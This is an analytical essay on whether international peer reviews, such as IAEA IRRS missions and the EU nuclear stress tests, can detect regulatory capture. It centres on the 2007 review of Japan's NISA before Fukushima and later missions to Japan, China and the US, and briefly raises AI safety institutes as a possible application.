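# International Peer Review of National Regulators as a Check on Capture

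## Regulatory capture and what a foreign review can detect

In an international peer review of a regulator, experts from several countries assess another country's regulator against an agreed standard and report what they find. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) organises such reviews of nuclear safety authorities, the International Monetary Fund assesses bank supervisors, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, reviews national systems for combating money laundering. Much of the review is technical, but the experts may also examine whether the regulator is independent of the industry it oversees, and they might report problems that its own government would rather not raise. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, though most cannot license or punish the companies that build the models. They also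 work close to the industry they examine, which raises the question of whether they could review one another as nuclear and financial regulators do.

### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body's decisions steadily shift towards the interests of the industry it oversees and away from the public interest. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation, and that the state designs and runs it mainly for the industry's benefit. Firms want things that only a state can give them, such as subsidies or barriers against new competitors. In the early 1930s, for instance, Texas and Louisiana set a 7,000-pound load limit for trucks that competed with the railways by serving two or more railway stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Carrigan and Coglianese,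 in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though it has become the standard reference for the idea.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think Stigler proves too little by inferring a rule's purpose from who gained by it. Nearly every rule benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will find them whether or not anyone captured the agency. Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation repeatedly moving away from the public interest and towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture must therefore give an account of the public interest that opponents could in principle prove wrong, show that policy shifted away from that interest, and show deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused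 a good part of the shift.

They admit that this standard will miss some real cases, but accept this because they think loose accusations are the more common error. In their view, even the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator that admitted no new trunk carriers between 1938 and Stigler's article, does not quite meet it. They also distinguish weak capture, where the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than with none, from strong capture, where the country would do better to scrap or replace the regime.

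Carpenter has since suggested, in ProMarket, that one can infer the public interest from the statutes a legislature passed. This approach would suit a foreign reviewer, who could compare what a regulator does with what its own law requires without judging what the host country ought to want.

The kind of capture that has caused most alarm in recent decades also differs from the kind Stigler described. Stigler's firms wanted more regulation to keep rivals out, but in what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, the industry gets weaker rules or weaker enforcement. This leaves fewer traces, because an import quota is written down, while reviewers have to know where to look to notice that nobody carried out an inspection. A team that spends two weeks in a country is unlikely to prove intent, but it can reasonably hope to find a bias toward the industry in the regulator's decisions, or arrangements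 that make such a bias likely.

### Money, jobs and a shared outlook

Some influence works through material interests, such as a bribe, the prospect of a job in the industry, or a budget that depends on the industry's fees. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) gives the example of the US Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks and appears to have courted fee-paying institutions by promising lax regulation. It let one of them, IndyMac, backdate a capital injection so that the bank looked sounder than it was. A reviewer with access to budgets, employment records and case files has a fair chance of detecting this kind of influence.

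Kwak's main subject, cultural capture, is harder to detect. It works through a shared outlook, and a regulator under its influence may sincerely believe that the industry's position is in the public interest. Kwak describes three channels of influence, in which regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people with higher status, and people in their social circle. The evidence comes mostly from laboratory experiments, in which people favour members of their own group even when the groups are random, and players with an arbitrary badge of high status get better deals in a market game. These settings are very different from bank supervision, but Kwak also gives an anecdote from a real supervisor. In 2010, staff of the new US consumer finance bureau visited a large financial institution. An employee of the institution's regulator said "No, I'm one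 of you" to an executive who had introduced himself, thinking the employee was one of the visitors.

Kwak (2016) concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that capture is hard to prove, because any regulatory decision has several possible causes and data on regulators' social lives are scarce. The industry usually has a respectable argument too. When a California customer sued Citibank over late fees on a credit card, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, proposed a rule during the case that favoured the bank. Twenty-five states backed the customer, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. Although this looks bad, one can argue that sparing banks fifty different sets of fee rules makes credit cheaper for everybody, and a regulator could have believed this without any influence from Citibank.

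Foreign reviewers have extra difficulty detecting cultural capture because many are regulators themselves. If they have the same training as their hosts and move in the same professional circles, they may see the shared outlook as good sense.

### Independence on paper and in practice

Because capture is hard to prove, reviewers tend to assess independence instead. Formal independence is what the law provides, such as how long the head of the agency serves, who can dismiss them, where the budget comes from, and whether a minister can overturn decisions. Actual independence is how independently the agency acts in its daily work. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, list signs that might be used to judge actual independence from industry, including the movement of staff between agency and firms, the frequency of contacts, the adequacy of the agency's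 budget, the outside professional activities of its board, and external influence on the rules it makes.

How well a regulator's formal independence predicts its actual independence is disputed. *De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) compared the two, and Gilardi and Maggetti conclude from it that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence from either politicians or industry. In their data on 16 European regulators, formal independence accounts for about 5% of the variation in actual independence from politicians. Germany's financial regulator seemed freer in practice than on paper, and Sweden's seemed less free.

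*Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) reached a result more favourable to the law. It covered seven sectors in seventeen Western European countries and used chief executive turnover as a proxy for independence in practice, measuring how long chief executives last and how often a new government brings a new one within six months. On this measure, formal independence matters, as do the rule of law and the number of political actors who can block a decision. The study is broader than the comparison of 16 agencies, but its proxy is cruder. A reviewer should probably treat a good statute as mild evidence of an independent agency.

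Both sets of figures, however, concern independence from politicians, and a regulator can be largely free of political control but still captured by the industry. Gilardi's index of formal independence considers whether an agency's money comes from the government or from other sources, such as levies on regulated firms, because an agency with its own income depends less on ministers. The Office of Thrift Supervision had that kind of income, and it sought out firms to supervise. Maggetti expects a trade-off, in which an agency that relies on the industry can better resist politicians. Reviewers who check only for ministerial interference could therefore mistake a captured regulator for an independent one.

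### Why a government may tolerate it

A minister or a parliamentary committee could in principle correct a captured regulator, but may not want to. A government that wants the industry to grow will see a strict regulator as an obstacle. If the industry exports, a public finding of weak supervision may lose it orders. The government may also depend on the firms for knowledge. Kwak quotes the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley on agencies that rely on information from the firms they oversee and lack the means to examine it sceptically. None of this requires corruption. Several US agencies relaxed banking rules before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, when there were plausible economic arguments that freer markets would make credit cheaper and easier to get.

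A foreign reviewer may not share the motives that lead to capture. The reviewer is not responsible for the host country's growth or exports, and their career does not usually depend on firms there. The argument for foreign review rests only on this difference in motive, since a foreign reviewer has no better access to documents than a domestic critic, and often has worse. The argument is weaker where the same multinational firms operate in both countries, or where the reviewer's own government is promoting the same industry at home.

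### How a peer review runs

Reviews in different fields follow much the same course. *Peer Review in Financial Integrity Matters* (Carraro and Jongen, 2020) describes it for reviews of corruption, taxation and money laundering. A review needs a standard, such as a treaty or a set of guidelines, and a basis, which may be a treaty duty or a request from the host. The next step is to set the scope. The IAEA reviews nuclear regulators at the state's request through its Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS). The agency's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS)* describes the service as modular, so that the agency can tailor it to the state's needs and priorities. When the OECD reviews a member's foreign aid, it agrees on three to five focus areas with that member.

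The host next writes a self-assessment, usually by filling in a questionnaire. Some reviews also collect other accounts, as in the Organization of American States' anti-corruption review, where civil society groups answer the same questionnaire as the government. A team of foreign experts reads the material and, in most reviews, visits the host. According to the IAEA's *Peer Review Service*, an IRRS mission has a team of 8 to 20 reviewers and a visit of 5 to 15 days, after several shorter preparatory meetings.

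The reviewers then draft a report and the host comments on it, often over several rounds. Control over the final text varies widely. In the OECD's Working Group on Bribery, every member present except the reviewed state must agree on the text, so the host cannot block it. The review under the UN Convention against Corruption gives the host a say over the final report. Only an executive summary is published unless the host allows publication of the full report, which just over half of states do, according to Carraro and Jongen. Follow-up ranges from nothing systematic in the UN review to a second mission of 5 to 10 days in the IAEA's. Most reviews end in recommendations and rely on pressure from other states and from the public at home. FATF goes further than most by keeping a public list of countries with weaknesses.

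### Audit and mutual learning

Auditors look for failure. They choose their own sample, check the client's statements against the records, and assume that the client may have something to hide. Peer reviewers mostly disclaim this role. The IAEA describes the IRRS as "neither an inspection nor an audit" but a way for regulators to learn from one another, and says it accepts different ways of organising a regulator. The Stanley Center (2019) quotes a similar disclaimer from the guidelines for the IAEA's nuclear security reviews.

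Conzelmann (2023), in *Peer reviews*, describes how OECD reviews can change what states do, both through comparison and collective learning and through pressure from peers and the public. There is some evidence that these two mechanisms interfere with each other. Carraro and Jongen's earlier study, *Leaving the doors open or keeping them closed*, drew on a survey and 43 interviews with people involved in the UN's human rights and anti-corruption reviews. Participants associated openness with more pressure on states and less mutual learning.

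A review designed to help the host learn can also be useful for detecting problems. Staff may talk more freely if they expect advice rather than blame, and states need a reason to volunteer for review. But this approach assumes that the host wants to know its own weaknesses. A captured regulator may not, nor may a government that is content with one, and a collegial visit gives the team few ways to look beyond what its hosts choose to tell it.

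### Five conditions for exposing capture

For a peer review to expose capture, five things have to go right, one after another.

1. Independence from industry is within the scope of the review. The host often has a hand in the scope, and can steer it towards technical matters.
2. The evidence reaches the reviewers. A self-assessment by a captured agency is a poor source on this point, so much depends on files, dissenting staff and outside critics.
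3. The reviewers recognise what they see. This is easier with a fee arrangement than with a shared outlook.
4. They write it down, and the finding survives the host's comments on the draft.
5. The finding is published in a form that outsiders can understand.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five conditions holds with probability 0.8, given that the ones before it held. The chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the review would miss capture about two times out of three.

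If an observer puts the probability of capture at 40% before the review, and reviewers wrongly report capture at 5% of sound regulators, then 400 of every 1,000 regulators would be captured. About 131 of those would receive an adverse report and 269 a clean one. Of the 600 sound regulators, 30 would receive an adverse report and 570 a clean one. Captured regulators would therefore receive 269 of the 839 clean reports, or about 32%. A clean report would lower the observer's estimate of the probability of capture from 40% to about 32%, and an adverse report would raise it to 81%.

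| Assumption | Chance of exposing capture | Probability of capture after a clean report | Probability of capture after an adverse report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each condition holds with probability 0.8 | 33% | 32% | 81% |
| Each condition holds with probability 0.95 | 77% | 14% | 91% |
| Four conditions at 0.8, one at 0.2 | 8% | 39% | 52% |

The bottom row shows that one weak stage is enough to make a review ineffective. If the host has removed almost all coverage of independence from the scope, excellent reviewers and full publication will not help much, and a clean report is almost no evidence against capture. The figure of 0.8 may also be too high. The same host can influence the scope, the self-assessment, the draft and sometimes the publication. A host with a captured regulator has the most reason to use that influence, so the conditions are most likely to fail when there is capture to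 detect.

A parliament or newspaper that treats a clean report as a certificate of independence will be more confident than the evidence allows, and may stop asking questions it would otherwise have asked. IAEA experts reviewed Japan's nuclear regulator in 2007, less than four years before the accident at Fukushima. The worry about false assurance is much older than peer review. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railways' federal regulator. Olney wrote that the Commission satisfied the "popular clamor" for supervision, while the supervision itself was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss warn that the letter shows only what one interested observer expected of the Commission, not how it behaved. But Olney saw that a regulator's reputation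 could be valuable to the companies it regulates, and a clean report from abroad adds to that reputation whether or not the regulator has earned it.

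## IAEA review missions to nuclear regulators

Japan's nuclear regulator received a largely favourable peer review in 2007. In 2012, after the Fukushima accident, a commission set up by Japan's parliament found that the industry had captured the regulator. Both the reviewers and the commission published detailed reports, so readers can compare what foreign experts saw on a visit with what investigators found when they had the power to demand documents.

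The 2007 review was an early mission of the IRRS, which the IAEA launched in 2006. By the end of 2024 the agency had carried out 149 IRRS missions, or about eight a year.

### How a mission works

According to the IAEA's *IRRS home*, the agency may recommend a mission to a state that has not asked for one, but the government still decides whether to have it. European Union law comes closest to making reviews compulsory. A 2009 directive, amended in 2014, requires member states to invite an international peer review of relevant parts of their nuclear safety framework and regulator at least once every ten years.

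A full mission covers modules 1 to 10, and two further modules are optional. Modules 1 to 4 cover what every country needs regardless of its facilities, including the legal framework and the regulator's place in government. Modules 5 to 9 cover the regulator's core work of authorisation, safety assessment, inspection, enforcement and writing rules. Module 10 covers emergencies. A state that wants to leave out an agency or a type of facility is supposed to justify the omission, and then receives a limited review.

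| Stage | Usual timing | The host's part |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 2 to 3 years before the visit | Decides whether to ask |
| Self-assessment | More than 9 months of work | Writes it |
| Preparatory meeting | 6 to 9 months before | Agrees the scope and the policy issues for discussion |
| Advance documents | 2 months before | Supplies them in English |
| Visit | 9 to 15 days | Gives interviews, arranges site visits, comments on the preliminary report |
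| Final report | Within 2 months of the host's last comments | Checks the facts again |
| Publication | After the final report | Decides whether to publish |
| Follow-up mission | 2 to 4 years later | Decides whether to ask |

In its self-assessment, the host also compares its questionnaire answers with the IAEA's requirements and drafts a plan of action. The host has therefore proposed a list of its own weaknesses before the foreign experts start reading. This saves the team time, but it also lets the host fill the agenda with real but harmless problems.

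An IAEA coordinator recruits the team, mostly senior regulators from other countries, and consults the host to avoid conflicts of interest. The consultation may keep out an expert with a commercial stake in the country, but it could also keep out a known critic.

During the visit the team reads documents, interviews staff and officials, and watches the regulator's inspectors at work. Watching an inspection is probably the closest the process comes to testing actual independence, although the inspectors know the team is watching. Findings usually do not change after the team leaves, so a host that wants softer wording has to get it during the visit.

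### What the standard requires

The main standard for these missions is the IAEA's GSR Part 1, which sets requirements for governments and regulators. It requires the government to ensure that the regulator is effectively independent in its safety decisions and functionally separate from bodies whose responsibilities or interests could unduly influence it. The team that went to Japan in 2007 used an older standard, GS-R-1, which was more specific about where pressure might come from. It required the regulator to be effectively independent both of organisations that promote nuclear technology and of those responsible for nuclear facilities. Neither standard relies on the term "capture", but a regulator that gave way to the power companies clearly would not have met GS-R-1.

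Reviewers sort their findings into three categories. A recommendation concerns something needed to meet the IAEA's safety requirements. A suggestion concerns an improvement that is not essential for meeting them. A good practice is an arrangement clearly better than what other countries generally have, and the team records it so that those countries can copy it.

A review team that makes a recommendation about the regulator's independence is telling the host government that it falls short of an international requirement. If the team makes only a suggestion, the government can fairly reply that it already complies.

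### The 2007 mission to Japan

Japan had rebuilt its system of nuclear regulation only a few years before the mission. In 1999 an accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura killed two workers, and investigators partly blamed the regulator of the time. The IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* describes what followed. In 2001 the government created the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) inside the energy agency of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which was also in charge of nuclear energy policy. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office double-checked NISA's work. After it emerged in 2002 that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima plants, had falsified safety records, parliament created another body to help with inspections.

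The review team therefore had good reason to ask about independence. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) records that ten experts from nine countries visited Tokyo from 25 to 30 June, led by André-Claude Lacoste, head of the French regulator. They reviewed only the regulation of nuclear power plants, excluding radiation protection. At NISA's request, they also looked at how the agency informed the public.

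While preparing the mission, the reviewers asked for "sufficient contact with reality", meaning meetings with local inspectors, the ministry, operators, local governments and non-governmental organisations. They then agreed the list of meetings with NISA. The introduction to their report mentions visits to one power station and several official bodies, and talks with industry representatives, but no meeting with a non-governmental organisation. Two NISA liaison officers also attended the team's own opening meeting, where the reviewers shared their first impressions of the documents.

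In the chapter on legislative and governmental responsibilities, the reviewers described NISA's position accurately. NISA was attached to the energy agency, and both that agency and the ministry above it promoted nuclear energy. The minister delegated nuclear regulation to NISA. The reviewers noted that the law required the minister to put safety first in any conflict with promotion, and they concluded that NISA was "effectively independent" of the energy agency, as GS-R-1 required. They suggested that future legislation could reflect this more clearly. The chapter's only recommendation was to clarify how NISA's role differed from that of the Nuclear Safety Commission.

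This conclusion is much narrower than the standard. It covers the energy agency but not the ministry, and the chapter contains no finding about independence from the power companies. Its support is also entirely formal, consisting of a legal duty on the minister and a ministry plan based on that duty. The reviewers cited no decision in which safety had taken priority over promotion.

The reviewers' comments on relations with the industry were warmer. They listed NISA's "relationship management" programme, which covered the public and the media as well as the companies, as a good practice. It included meetings between NISA's director general and the presidents of the power companies, and a pocket handbook of ten rules for inspectors, intended to promote trust with plant staff. If anything, the reviewers thought NISA too harsh, because they had the impression that it overruled operators instead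 of listening to them. They suggested that NISA continue to build frank, open but formal relations.

Some of what the IAEA reviewers wrote about NISA's staff looks more worrying in hindsight. NISA's policy staff came from the ministry and spent their careers moving among its departments, so an official might regulate nuclear power for three years and then work elsewhere in the ministry that promoted it. Its technical experts mostly came from the private sector, including manufacturers and operators. Gilardi and Maggetti list the movement of staff between an agency and the firms it oversees as a sign of weak independence, but the reviewers treated these careers as a question of competence. They worried that NISA might lose some expertise through rotation, and listed its recruitment and training policy as another good practice. They also noted that NISA had no formal system for staff to raise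 concerns, but did not include this in that chapter's list of findings.

### The accident and the finding of capture

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the tsunami that followed flooded the site to a height of about 14 to 15 metres, where the main buildings stood at an elevation of 10 metres. In 2002 TEPCO had voluntarily raised its estimate of the highest tsunami to 5.7 metres. NISA never reviewed that figure, according to the IAEA's *Final Fukushima Mission Report*, which a fact-finding team wrote in the months after the accident. The reactors lost cooling, three of the cores were damaged, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

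The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), set up by Japan's parliament, called the accident "manmade" and the relationship between NISA and the companies "a typical example of 'regulatory capture'". It called NISA's independence from politicians, operators and the ministries promoting nuclear energy "a mockery".

The commission's evidence for this included the regulators' conduct as well as their organisational structure. When considering a new rule, the regulators would ask the operators about their plans. NISA told operators they need not plan for a long loss of all power at a plant, then asked them to write the report justifying this. It tacitly accepted long delays in strengthening Fukushima Daiichi against earthquakes, and by the time of the accident TEPCO had done none of the required work on units 1 to 3. NAIIC found that the Federation of Electric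 Power Companies, the industry's lobbying association, had helped weaken a revision of the earthquake safety guidelines. TEPCO opposed new rules because they might interrupt its reactors' operation or weaken its position in lawsuits.

This is a strong case of capture under Carpenter and Moss's demanding definition. The commission showed that rules and enforcement had shifted away from safety, and that companies with a clear motive had deliberately applied pressure. It also thought that NISA had been captured partly because it lacked expertise. An agency that rotates its officials every two or three years will often know less than the engineers it regulates, and may have to rely on their judgment. The 2007 reviewers worried about rotation, so they had come close to identifying one cause of capture, but they did not connect it with independence.

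NISA failed to answer several requests for the material on power loss, so the commission had to use its legal authority to demand documents, which a peer review team does not have.

### Did the reviewers miss capture, or fail to make Japan act?

The record leaves open whether the reviewers missed the capture of NISA or saw at least part of the problem but had no means under the IRRS of making Japan act.

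The second reading is more comfortable for the IAEA, which also has a duty to promote nuclear energy, and the agency's 2011 fact-finding team leaned towards it. The team found that NISA's independence and the division of labour between NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission were unclear, and added that the 2007 mission had "already highlighted" both points. This is fair on the division of labour, about which the 2007 mission made a formal recommendation, but it gives the mission too much credit on independence. The 2007 reviewers had concluded that NISA was independent and had asked only for the law to show this more clearly.

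The IAEA has a better case on severe accidents, those worse than a plant's design allows for. Its later study, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, reports that the 2007 team noticed that companies took measures against such accidents "on a voluntary basis" and suggested that NISA develop a systematic approach. The team had identified a weakness that directly affected how the accident unfolded, but its host took no effective action. Even so, when the team saw a regulator leaving an important matter to the industry, it treated this as a gap in technical policy rather than as a sign of who was in charge.

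Little in the IRRS encouraged Japan to act on that advice. Morimoto and Sawada (2021), in *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body*, first published in Japanese in 2011, point out that the government had not asked for a follow-up mission. The IAEA now encourages a follow-up within four years, and the accident happened three years and nine months after the first visit, so a follow-up was not yet late by that standard. But NISA's leadership had already changed twice, and nobody leading the agency in 2011 had led it when the reviewers made their suggestions. The director general who hosted the reviewers left in July 2007, a month after the visit and five months before the final report, and his successor left in 2009.

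On independence itself, however, the first reading fits better. In its later study the IAEA concluded that "in retrospect" NISA had lacked the necessary legal independence from those who promoted nuclear energy, because it was a department under a minister who was also responsible for nuclear energy policy. The 2007 reviewers had already stated these facts on the same page as their finding that NISA complied with the standard. The team therefore had the evidence, and the failure lay in the conclusion it drew or was willing to write down. The published text does not show which. Its suggestion that the law might reflect NISA's independence "more clearly" could be a polite expression of doubt, or it could be meant literally.

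The reviewers mostly did not see the evidence of capture by the companies. According to NAIIC, the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, so NISA knew this a year before the visit. The executive summary of the 2007 report does not mention tsunamis. In the reviewers' defence, a mission examines how a regulator works, not whether a particular plant is safe against floods, and six days is very little time. But a team could have chosen a few costly safety questions and followed each through NISA's files to see who had raised it, how the companies had replied and what NISA had done next. That would have tested NISA's actual independence, and it might have turned up the correspondence on power loss or the tsunami estimate that nobody had checked.

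The reviewers' impression that NISA overruled the companies and the commission's seemingly contradictory finding may both be accurate. The team also noted that NISA made many detailed decisions itself. A regulator can be overbearing about paperwork and minor technical points but give way on expensive questions, such as whether to strengthen old reactors. Visitors who attend meetings and watch a routine inspection would mostly see the overbearing behavior, and could reasonably mistake it for independence.

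The reviewers and the commission also judged some of the same facts differently. Japan had repeatedly amended its nuclear laws after accidents. The IAEA's team listed this as a good practice and called it "highly commendable", whereas NAIIC saw a series of stopgaps by a government that never reviewed its laws as a whole. The commission had the benefit of hindsight. But a country that changes its rules only after accidents may well have a regulator that cannot impose costs on the industry at any other time, and a reviewer looking for capture could have asked about that in 2007.

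The evidence suggests that the reviewers missed the capture of NISA but noticed several of the conditions that made it possible. More power to enforce their findings would have helped with severe accidents but not with independence, because the reviewers had told Japan that it met the independence standard.

Morimoto and Sawada contrast NISA with the Swedish regulator of the early 1990s. In 1992 an incident at the Barsebäck plant exposed a hazard that safety reviews everywhere had overlooked, and the head of the Swedish agency asked the government to have outsiders examine the agency's competence. The team included foreign nuclear regulators and people from aircraft safety, who presumably did not share the nuclear profession's assumptions. It found that the agency did good work but had not documented many of its procedures, and the agency then built a system to correct this. Because Sweden's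 regulator wanted to know what it had missed, the case is a poor guide to what a review can do with an unwilling host.

### The missions to Japan's new regulator

Japan abolished NISA after the accident and in September 2012 created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which is separate from the economy ministry. The follow-up mission that the IAEA had recommended in 2011 never took place in its original form. A new mission with a far wider scope visited Tokyo from 10 to 22 January 2016. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016), it covered research reactors, radioactive waste, radiation sources and emergency preparedness as well as power plants.

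At the end of the visit, the IAEA (2016) announced that the team of 19 outside experts and five IAEA staff had found that Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) had demonstrated independence and transparency. The team was more critical of the NRA's competence, urging it to attract experienced staff. It also asked Japan to change its law so that inspectors could work more effectively.

Japan did change its system. A follow-up team visited from 14 to 21 January 2020 (IAEA, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to Japan*, 2020) and found a new inspection programme under which NRA inspectors could enter nuclear facilities unannounced at any time. This is good evidence that a peer review can lead to stronger regulation. The reviewers recommended a specific change in the law, a follow-up was arranged, and the government made the change. But the accident had already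 persuaded Japan that it needed a stricter regulator, which gave the government a reason to act that it had lacked at the time of the 2007 review.

The reviewers' attitude to the industry had changed less. Ramzi Jammal of the Canadian regulator, who led the follow-up team, encouraged the NRA to interact more with nuclear companies and said that frequent communication "does not compromise regulatory independence" (IAEA, 2020). He may well be right, since a regulator that never talks to operators will miss things that they know. But Japan's previous regulator had won praise for its relations with the industry.

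The pool of reviewers is also small. Philippe Jamet led the 2016 team as a commissioner of the French regulator, and he had given the closing remarks at the 2007 mission as a senior IAEA official. This illustrates how readily people move between the IAEA and the national regulators that supply its experts, though it does not imply that he was biased.

The most recent mission ran from 26 January to 6 February 2026, and the IAEA sent its report to Japan on 6 May, according to *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026), published by the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). On the second day of the visit, the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, raised a concern about independence in *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026). The statement draws on government data about staff on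 loan to the NRA from private companies, whose number has risen considerably since 2012. Some come from companies that the NRA regulates or from their subcontractors, and some work in the departments that handle regulation and licensing.

The group concedes that staff on loan from industry are a small share of the NRA's 1,064 employees, and that the rules forbid them to handle business connected with their own company. These loans may be a sensible answer to the shortage of expertise that reviewers have criticised since 2007, but they also bring in people who will return to the industry. An outside group can count the loaned staff from published figures, but only someone with access to the NRA's case files can check whether the conflict-of-interest rule works. A foreign review team is in a good position to ask for those files.

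### China and the United States

China hosted a full mission that ended on 11 July 2025. The country then had 59 reactors in operation, 32 under construction and 21 more planned, so its regulator has to supervise one of the fastest expansions in the world. The regulator belongs to the environment ministry, which gives it more distance from energy policy than NISA had, but the state appoints the regulator and also largely owns the companies that run the reactors.

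The 24-member team spent 12 days in China and observed inspections or other oversight at seven kinds of site, including a power plant and a hospital. Its leader, Mark Foy, a former head of the British regulator, said that China had made impressive progress in building "a capable and independent regulatory body" (IAEA, 2025). The recommendations and suggestions that the agency gave as examples concerned emergency plans, inspection planning, safety culture and the updating of rules, and none concerned independence.

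One of the good practices was regular, high-level meetings between the regulator and all senior figures in the industry, meant to ensure "a common understanding" of safety priorities. These closely resemble the meetings with company presidents in NISA's programme. Such meetings can spread knowledge of safety problems quickly, but they are also an obvious channel for the shared outlook that Kwak calls cultural capture. An observer cannot tell which effect is stronger without knowing whether the regulator ever uses the meetings to demand something expensive.

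None of this is evidence that the Chinese regulator is captured. But IAEA teams have now called three regulators in these two countries independent, and one of them was NISA, so the word alone should change an outside observer's opinion very little. A report describing specific cases in which the regulator overruled a company at real cost would be much more informative.

The United States hosted a mission in 2010 and a follow-up in 2014. The government has since tightened its control over the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress designed to be independent of the president. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant rules to the White House for review. In May he ordered the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its members. Supporters of these changes argue that the commission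 had become so cautious that it was blocking useful reactors, which is a complaint about overregulation rather than capture. But the changes bear directly on GSR Part 1's requirement of independence in safety decisions, and IAEA reviewers can examine them only if the government that made them invites a mission.

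## The European nuclear stress tests after Fukushima

An IRRS mission examines one country at a time. After the Fukushima accident, European regulators instead put the same questions to every EU country with nuclear power plants at the same time, reviewed one another's answers and published the results. These "stress tests" examined how well reactors would withstand extreme events. They did not assess whether regulators were independent of the industry, but they allowed a comparison of what different regulators had required of their operators, which a mission to a single country cannot offer.

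### How the exercise worked

EU heads of government called for the tests on 25 March 2011, two weeks after the accident. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) drafted a specification in April. The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), which brings together senior national regulators and the European Commission, agreed the final text in May. ENSREG's *Peer review report* (2012) describes a stress test as a targeted reassessment of a plant's safety margins, meaning how far conditions could go beyond what its designers planned for before its safety functions failed. The specification covered natural hazards such as earthquakes and floods, the loss of electrical power and cooling, and the management of severe accidents.

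Operators had until 31 October 2011 to reassess their own plants and propose improvements. National regulators then had two months to check this work, add their own requirements and write a national report. Foreign reviewers received the reports at the start of 2012. Seventeen countries took part voluntarily: the 14 EU members with working reactors, Switzerland, Ukraine, and Lithuania, which was dismantling its plant.

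More than 70 reviewers from 24 countries carried out the peer review, most of them experienced regulators. Countries without nuclear power could also nominate reviewers, and an Austrian represented them on the supervising board. Philippe Jamet, who later led the 2016 mission to Japan, chaired the board. At least three experts read each national report, and the reviewers sent more than 2,000 written questions. In February they met in Luxembourg for two weeks, split into one team per topic. Every country presented its report to all three teams and answered questions. Reviewers sat out the discussion of their own country.

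In March, teams of eight visited each country for three or four days. No reviewer visited their own country, and the team, not the host, chose which plant to see. The national regulator could comment on the draft country report, but the team decided the final text. Teams visited eight more stations after the main report came out in April, according to the trade publication NS Energy. The European Commission's *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012) gives a total of 23 sites visited, at a time when the EU had 58 sites with working reactors.

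The reviewers' plant visits were narrow in scope. According to the German Environment Ministry's *Review of European nuclear power plants to be continued*, reviewers at Grafenrheinfeld in Germany looked at emergency preparedness and checked whether specific equipment was available, but did not evaluate the plant as a whole.

### What the reviewers found

National regulators concluded that no plant had to close for technical reasons, but practically every plant needed improvements. The European Commission estimated that the improvements would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor, and perhaps €10 billion to €25 billion in total. At four reactors in two countries, operators would have less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or cooling. Ten reactors had no on-site instruments for measuring earthquakes.

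The most telling result about regulators was that many plants still lacked safety measures recognized long before Fukushima. The Commission found that in many instances plants had yet to adopt protections that countries around the world had agreed on after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. ENSREG found the same pattern in the protection of the containment, the last barrier against a release of radioactivity. Experts had known before Fukushima that plants needed equipment to prevent hydrogen explosions and relieve excess pressure. Several countries had installed it but others had not, and the reviewers called for urgent action. They also wrote that some timetables "appear to delay unnecessarily" the correction of known weaknesses in severe accident management.

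Many national reports did not assess natural hazards as the specification required. Operators were supposed to assume ever higher floods until they found the "cliff edge", the level at which a small further rise would cause a sudden loss of safety. Only a few countries did this. Many others argued that a flood above the design level was too improbable to assess, even though Fukushima had happened only a few months earlier. Nearly half the countries also cited general safety margins for earthquakes instead of using one of the established methods to calculate them. The reviewers asked regulators to consider requiring the missing flood assessments, and recommended that WENRA write common guidance and that countries re-evaluate natural hazards at least every ten years.

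### What comparison can show about a regulator

| | Single IRRS mission | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The regulator and its legal framework | The safety margins of power plants |
| Countries reviewed together | 1 | 17 |
| Questions | The same standard, but the host helps set the scope | One specification for all |
| Site visits | The host arranges them | The review team chose the plant |
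| Publication | The host decides | All national and country reports |
| Independence from industry | Can be examined | Outside the specification |

The main advantage of asking all the regulators at once is that an unusual answer stands out. If several regulators have made their operators install equipment against hydrogen explosions and another has not, outsiders can ask that regulator why. When the IAEA team in Japan noticed in 2007 that companies took measures against severe accidents voluntarily, it had no such set of answers for comparison. A comparison might have made Japan's approach look stranger. But a total loss of power also exceeded the original design assumptions at most European plants, although nearly all had some protection against it.

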